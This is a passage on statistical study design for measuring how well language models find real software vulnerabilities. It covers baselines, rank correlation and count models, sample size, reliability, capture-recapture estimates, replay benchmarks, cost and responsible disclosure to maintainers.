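A good baseline can show which part of a system helps. One prize-winning fuzzer, DARWIN, learned which kinds of random change to make to its inputs. Schloegel and colleagues replaced the learning with random choices and found no significant difference. Researchers could test an AI scaffold the same way, by having one version send the model to random files. If that version finds as many bugs as the one in which the model picks the files, the model's choices aren't helping. Researchers should also run an ordinary fuzzer on the same projects to show which bugs can be found without a language model.

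Both papers also show why the study should count confirmed vulnerabilities. After AFL removed duplicates, Klees and colleagues still had 57,142 "unique" crashes in one program, and nine patches fixed all of them. CVE IDs are better but still unreliable. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs claimed in 35 papers and found that developers had acknowledged or fixed only 43%. Another 26% were still hidden from the public, maintainers had ignored 20%, and 11% were invalid. Some of the ignored reports concerned projects abandoned years earlier, which is why the sampling rule above requires projects whose maintainers still respond.

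### Comparing a coding score with a security score

Rank correlation measures whether two lists put the models in the same order. It uses only each model's position, so a model that finds 700 bugs counts the same as one that finds seven if both come first. The usual formula is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two positions. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

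Shi and colleagues supply data for an example in *SWE-Test*. During the 12-hour searches, they also measured how much new code each model reached.

| Model | Coverage score | Position | Confirmed bugs | Position | *d*² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 0.314 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.298 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.290 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.282 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
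| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.250 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The differences add up to 2, so *ρ* is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. With only five pairs, a correlation this high would arise by chance about one time in 24. Coverage was also a poor guide to the number of bugs found within a single project. On CPython, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest coverage and found no bugs, while Qwen3.8-Max-Preview found two with much less coverage.

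Rank correlation can't say how many bugs to expect. For that, researchers can use a count model, a formula for predicting whole numbers that can't fall below zero:

log(expected yield) = *a* + *b* × coding score + *c* × security score

Because of the logarithm, each point of score multiplies the expected yield instead of adding to it. If the scores are log-odds, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is one point. A *c* of 0.7 would then mean that one more point on the security benchmark doubles a model's expected yield if its coding score stays the same. Models that find nothing can stay in the analysis, because an expected yield of 0.5 often produces a count of zero.

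Poisson regression, the simplest model for bug counts, assumes that bugs turn up independently. A negative binomial model allows for bugs that turn up in groups, which would otherwise make the results look more certain than they are.

To find out whether the security score improves predictions, researchers should fit the formula with the coding score alone, the security score alone, and both. Adding a second score never worsens the fit to existing data, so they should compare the versions on models left out of the fitting. They can leave out all of one developer's models, fit the formula to the rest, predict the omitted models' yields, and repeat this for each developer. Every version should include the release date, since scores and discoveries both rise over time. The results might look like this invented example.

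| Information used | Typical error on an unseen developer's models |
| --- | --- |
| Release date | Wrong by a factor of 2.4 |
| Release date and coding score | Wrong by a factor of 1.9 |
| Release date and security score | Wrong by a factor of 1.6 |
| All three | Wrong by a factor of 1.6 |

Here the security score improves the forecast, and the coding score adds nothing once the security score is known. If the last two rows had both been 1.9, the same as with the coding score, the security benchmark would have been unnecessary for forecasting.

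### How many models the study needs

Suppose the true correlation between a benchmark score and yield is 0.5. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real relationship, known as 80% power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of models they need is roughly

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ × log((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

For a correlation *r* of 0.5, the Fisher transform *z* is 0.549 and the required sample size *n* is about 29 models. A study of seven models, like the one on Windows components, would have only about a 20% chance of detecting this correlation.

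The formula also assumes that the models are independent, but models from one developer tend to have similar training data and methods. Suppose 28 models come from seven families of four, and two models from the same family correlate at 0.7 on both score and yield. The 28 models then provide about as much information as 11 unrelated models (28 / (1 + 3 × 0.7 × 0.7)). Adding a model from a new developer therefore adds more information than adding a fifth model from a family already in the study.

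Showing that the security score adds information about yield beyond the coding score is harder still. If the coding score correlates with yield at 0.70, the security score with yield at 0.75, and the two scores with each other at 0.85, the correlation between security score and yield falls to about 0.41 after controlling for the coding score. Detecting that takes about 45 independent models. Models whose two scores disagree, such as one that codes well but does badly on security tasks, are particularly useful. Running the same model at several reasoning settings also helps a little, since it changes the scores without changing the training data.

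### What noise does to a correlation

Benchmark scores and yields both contain some luck. If a model found seven vulnerabilities in one search, its average over many such searches could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14. Reliability is the share of the differences between models that reflects real differences instead of luck. Noise shrinks the correlation that researchers observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of yield)

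The table shows the effect on a true correlation of 0.7.

| Reliability of score | Reliability of yield | Observed correlation | Models needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 20 |

Searching four times as many similar projects would raise the reliability of yield from 0.5 to 0.8. Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the projects into two random halves and checking whether the models that do well on one half also do well on the other. More runs on the same projects help less, because the results still depend on which projects happened to be selected.

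Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without measurement noise. This corrected figure is the right one for judging whether two abilities are related. Someone forecasting discoveries from an actual benchmark score should use the uncorrected figure, because that score contains noise. The correction also widens the margin of error, and it can produce a correlation above 1 if the researchers underestimate reliability.

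### Estimating how many bugs there were to find

If a model finds few vulnerabilities, the model may be weak or the project may have few bugs left. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can help tell these apart. An ecologist catches some fish in a lake, marks and releases them, and later catches another batch. If most of the second batch have marks, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake.

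Two models searching the same code can play the part of the two catches. In the CyberGym experiment, GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. Chapman's formula, a version of the method for small samples, estimates the total number of findable bugs as

(7 + 1) × (22 + 1) / (4 + 1) − 1 = 35.8

The estimated total is about 36 bugs, of which the two models found 25. This estimate is very rough, with a 95% interval of about 28 to 93. If both models had found three of the same bugs instead of four, the estimate would be 45, and with five it would be 30.

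The figure is also probably too low, because the formula assumes that every bug is equally easy to find. Suppose some projects contain 10 easy bugs, which each model finds 80% of the time, and 90 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each model finds 17 bugs and the two share about seven, nearly all of them easy. The large overlap makes the models seem to have found a good part of what is there, so the formula gives about 38 bugs when there are 100. Bugs that neither model could ever find don't affect the overlap, so "findable" means findable by models like these in this scaffold.

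A study with 30 models could do better by grouping bugs according to how many models found each one. If many bugs were each found by only one model, there are probably many more that no model found.

### Replaying past discoveries

An easier design tests which models can find recently discovered bugs in the code as it was before each fix. HoF-Bench did this for AISLE's CVEs. The right answers are already public, so the maintainers have no new reports to judge. Every model can search the same code, and researchers can repeat the test as often as they like. They can also put several bugs into one program, as do two fuzzing benchmarks that Schloegel and colleagues describe. Magma adds old bugs to a newer version of a program, and RevBugBench undoes fixes.

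The main risk is that the models have read about the bugs. Wang and colleagues avoided this in a small replay by using 142 vulnerabilities disclosed after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Without descriptions of the bugs, the model triggered five of them (3.5%), the same rate as on the whole benchmark, so there is no sign that memory helped it.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) ran a similar check on an agent that reproduces Linux kernel vulnerabilities. At its highest reasoning setting, the agent reproduced 34 of 58 vulnerabilities (59%) from before the training cutoff and 22 of 42 (52%) from after it. The researchers first confirmed that both groups had a similar mix of bug types, and any such comparison should do the same. But the six-point gap has a margin of error of about 20 points, so memory could still have made a considerable difference.

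Fresh cases are a more dependable solution. *N-Day-Bench* takes new GitHub security advisories every month and gives the model the code from just before the patch. *ZeroDayBench* tests whether agents can find and patch 22 new critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects. It concludes that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 cannot yet solve the tasks on their own. A test this hard may not separate weaker models, since all of them could score close to zero.

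Even with no leakage, a replay gives an agent no credit for finding a different genuine bug, an objection raised by Shi and colleagues. In CyberGym, such bugs included nine zero-days that agents found by accident, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. Of the 759 inputs that crashed a patched program, 35 still crashed the latest version, and these led to the zero-days.

Replaying past vulnerability discoveries can't test how well a model does on code with nothing to find, or whether maintainers would accept its reports. If benchmark scores predict replay results, that mostly shows that one benchmark predicts another. Replays are best used to test the scaffold and drop uninformative tasks before spending the larger budget on current software.

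One compromise is to run the models on today's code, report the real bugs, seal a record of the models' findings, and return a year later. By then, other people will have found more bugs in the same version. The researchers can check which of these the models missed, and none of those bugs were public when the models ran.

### Cost, maintainers and moving targets

Running 30 models ten times on each of 40 projects would take 12,000 runs, or $120,000 at $10 each. Wang and colleagues put the cost of one full CyberGym evaluation at about $3,000 with extended reasoning switched off, so evaluating 30 models would cost about $90,000. Their 300-task subset would cost about a fifth of that. If money is short, cutting runs makes more sense than cutting models, because a correlation depends more on the number of models, while ten runs matter most for deciding which of two particular models is better.

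People's time may be harder to find. Wang and colleagues cite research in which security experts took about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. At that rate, reproducing 300 findings would take about 1,500 hours, so the rules should require each finding to come with an input or test that demonstrates it.

The check relies on maintainers to judge reports, but they didn't volunteer for this work, and many already receive too many reports. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, although the time from report to fix hadn't noticeably changed. Researchers running the check should ask projects for consent before the draw and agree on a weekly limit, with exceptions for urgent flaws. They could also pay maintainers for their time, at the same rate whether or not they accept a report.

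Some bugs will still be secret when the researchers want to publish. Finders commonly give maintainers 90 days to release a fix, which assumes that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. In the CyberGym experiment, GPT-5 found four of the seven bugs that GPT-4.1 found. Both models searched the same projects in the same scaffold, so this isn't a general rate, but it suggests that a bug one model can find may not stay secret for long. Researchers should therefore report serious bugs as soon as they confirm them. Early reporting doesn't spoil the comparison, because the other models are still searching the frozen version offline. The first publication can give only the counts, and the details can follow once fixes are out.

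If researchers repeat the study a year later, developers will have fixed many of the bugs and written new code. Lbath and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether bugs run out. One study found no clear decline in mature software, and another found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. To allow for such changes, the researchers could rerun a few of the original models on the new versions. If those models found 40 bugs in the first year and 20 in the second, the targets have probably become about twice as hard for them, and a new model that finds 20 in the second year has done better than one that found 20 in the first. Open-weight models are best for this, because a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers.
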